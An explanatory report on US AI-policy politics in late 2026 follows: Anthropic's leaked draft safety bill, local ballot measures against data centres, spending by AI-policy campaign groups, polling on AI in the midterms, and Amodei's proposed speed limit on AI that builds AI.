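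Casar said that the bill would not pause every AI system and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Several AI company employees endorsed it. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safety, praised the sponsors but declined to support the ban, saying it wanted "a more measured approach". In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

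### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October, Politico published a confidential draft law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, as Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) summarised. The draft was weaker than Amodei's public proposals. A cybersecurity newsletter, BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*, set out its main terms:

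- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.
- The harm would have to come from biological weapons, a cyberattack or loss of control.
- A federal judge would make the decision.
- AI companies could pay the evaluators who assessed them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.
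- The law would override some state rules on disclosure and incident reporting.

The word "imminent" could let a company release a dangerous model. Evaluators might find that a model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, but an attack would still take months of laboratory work, and nobody may know of anyone planning one. Lawyers for Anthropic or a rival could then argue that the risk was serious but not imminent.

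*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, who edits the AI policy news site Transformer, argues that the draft might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now, and that passing it could use up the political chance to pass something stronger.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the company had shared the draft with a few offices that wanted to see its ideas as a bill. He said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were so new. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that legislators treat a company's draft as what the company is asking for. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc,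 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the bill.

This episode shows how specialists can affect safety legislation without much public attention. The objections came mainly from people who already cared about AI safety and could see the difference between two complicated bills. Most voters who say they want AI regulated could not have told that one was weaker.

### Forty votes against data centres

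Ordinary voters had a much clearer effect on construction. *The AI factions*, a guide to AI politics (Gage, 2026), reports that on 3 November voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, with the industry winning only in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures covered ten states, with almost 20 in Ohio.

Voters in Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban on data centres into the city's charter, while those in Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating conditions on large developers that want tax breaks, according to reporting quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the computing capacity that companies plan to add in the United States, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* reported the next day (Hashim, 2026).

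Fewer data centres could slow frontier AI, because training new models takes enormous computing power. But a local ban doesn't affect what companies do with the computing power they already have. A company that runs short could keep training its most advanced model and make customers wait, which would reduce AI's benefits before its risks. It could also build in another state or abroad. A safety test, by contrast, applies to a dangerous model wherever the company trained it.

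Amodei sees hostility to data centres as mostly an outlet for wider worries about the economy. He thinks companies should pay for any rise in electricity prices, and that politicians should deal with the economic worries directly. He may be underrating complaints about bills and water, which people would have even if their jobs were safe.

### How the campaign groups did

Groups on both sides of the AI regulation debate spent a combined $72.3 million on campaigns, according to Gage. Groups that support safety rules spent $44.4 million and pro-industry groups spent $27.9 million, but the pro-industry network Leading the Future still had more than $20 million left.

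| Group | What it wants | Result in the general election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | Lost all three competitive races it chose; won in safe seats and one Florida district |
| Public First | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Less power for AI companies | All six candidates it opposed lost |
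| Guardrails Alliance | To make AI industry money a political liability | All five candidates it opposed lost |

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future's biggest bet was the state's Senate race. The group spent at least $3.2 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, who lost. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Hashim counts this as the only competitive race the group entered, while Gage counts three, but both agree that it won none.

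The two groups in the last rows of the table have a record of 11 out of 11, but both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so only ten different candidates lost. Most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

Results within each group suggest that the wave mattered more. Public First supports safety rules and has received $40 million from Anthropic, but most of the Republicans it backed also lost. In Florida's 25th district, its candidate, Republican Scott Singer, lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future. If voters had been choosing mainly between safety and the industry, Singer should have had the advantage.

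A few results are harder to credit to the wave. Guardrails Alliance also helped defeat Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in San Francisco with Public First's support and will now be able to work on federal law. But he was a Democrat in one of the most Democratic cities in the country, and he was well known for other reasons.

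### Why the midterms weren't a vote on AI

Some accounts say AI played a large part in the 2026 midterm results. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) reported that anger about data centres helped shape key races. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

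Far fewer voters chose AI when pollsters let them name an issue themselves. Just before the election, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that fewer than 0.5% of voters in a New York Times/Siena University poll said AI or data centres would matter most to their vote. The economy came first, with 22%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% chose AI as the country's most important problem. These results don't contradict the exit poll, because a person can call several issues "major" and still vote mainly on prices.

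Candidates evidently thought AI was a useful campaign subject. The Democrats' House campaign committee suggested messages about AI and data centres to outside groups in almost half of its key races. Technology and AI ranked sixth among subjects in Democratic advertising, ahead of crime. Most of this messaging was about costs, jobs and corruption, but one advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction. Republicans also campaigned on the subject, and a super PAC backed by Trump attacked Democrats for their own links to data centres.

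AI may therefore have helped Democrats by adding to complaints that voters already had. It may also have decided a few people's votes, which can matter in a close race. But a vote for a Democrat who promised lower electricity bills doesn't show what the voter thinks about testing frontier models. The ballot measures are better evidence because they were about a single subject, though that subject was data centres rather than model testing.

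Politicians are already treating the result as a mandate. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed AI safeguards and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. She would naturally read the result this way because she helped write the FRONTIER Act. Her reading could matter even if it is wrong, because members of Congress act on what they think voters want.

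### A speed limit for AI that builds AI

On 30 November, Amodei published a more detailed plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five elements for a federal law:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
3. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access much like an employee's.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without a break.
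5. Government would be able to slow the frontier as a whole.

Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic will wait 14 days for now, and it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not seem to expect the delay to cost much.

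Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. He has a point about the waiting period. If every company waits 90 days, the leader keeps its lead, and Anthropic is at or near the front. The leaked draft also gives people reason to check what Anthropic asks for in private. But the plan would restrict Anthropic too, and the company with the strongest model gives up the most when it can't use that model for research. Legislators could reduce the danger of capture by writing the rules themselves and having the government choose the evaluators.

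The plan also had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic more generally, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) in the conservative magazine National Review. Safety researchers thought it too weak. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) called it a step in the right direction, but argued that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland thinks the United States should pause its research quickly and try to negotiate a deal. Amodei considers a pause neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous AI by only two or three days.

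Amodei's hopeful introduction didn't win over his critics either. He begins with his early career in biology and his hope that AI will help cure disease. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found this the most frustrating part, because Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if people make the right choices without arguing for it. Mowshowitz already follows AI policy closely, so his reaction is weak evidence of how a less committed reader would respond.

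### What each measure would do

By early December 2026, the measures that had passed were state laws and local votes. Congress had not passed a law setting safety standards for frontier AI.

| Measure | Main purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | Reduce catastrophic risk through disclosure | Passed in California, New York and Illinois |
| FRONTIER Act | Reduce catastrophic risk | Before Congress |
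| Anthropic's draft bill | Reduce catastrophic risk, and override some state laws | Under revision |
| Amodei's five principles | Reduce catastrophic risk by testing and slowing development | Proposal, with some voluntary steps by Anthropic |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Develop the tools for a slowdown | Request to the government |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development | Before Congress |
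| Local ballot measures | Restrict construction | Voters decided 40 of 41 against data centres |
| California's SB 243 | Protect children and other users of companion chatbots | Law since 2025 |
| Anthropic's jobs framework | Protect workers, for example with wage insurance | Proposal |

Both federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hashim expects the next Congress to pass something stronger than the FRONTIER Act within months, with compulsory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. He argues that the industry's losses will make politicians less afraid of its money. In this way, general hostility to AI could lead to specific safety rules, even if few voters asked for them.

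Despite the size of their victory, Democrats still need Republican votes to pass most bills. WilmerHale counts 55 Democratic senators and 256 Democratic members of the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would have to win over five Republicans. To override a Trump veto, they would need 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican members of the House. Hashim thinks the defeat could make Trump more willing to sign bills, but says that nothing about him is certain.

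Democrats also disagree with one another. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) points out that very different kinds of Democrats won, and that voters will judge the party by whether its AI policies improve their daily lives. This could make safety rules a lower priority. A family would notice a lower electricity bill or a safer chatbot for their daughter, but they may never hear about a test that stopped a model that could have helped someone start an epidemic.

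WilmerHale expects the new majority to begin with hearings and subpoenas, on topics including how companies test their models and whether the government's testing centre has enough staff. Hearings could uncover dangers that companies have kept quiet about. But the firm advises its clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. A cautious company might respond by promising less, and until Congress passes a law, the federal government has to rely mostly on voluntary promises.
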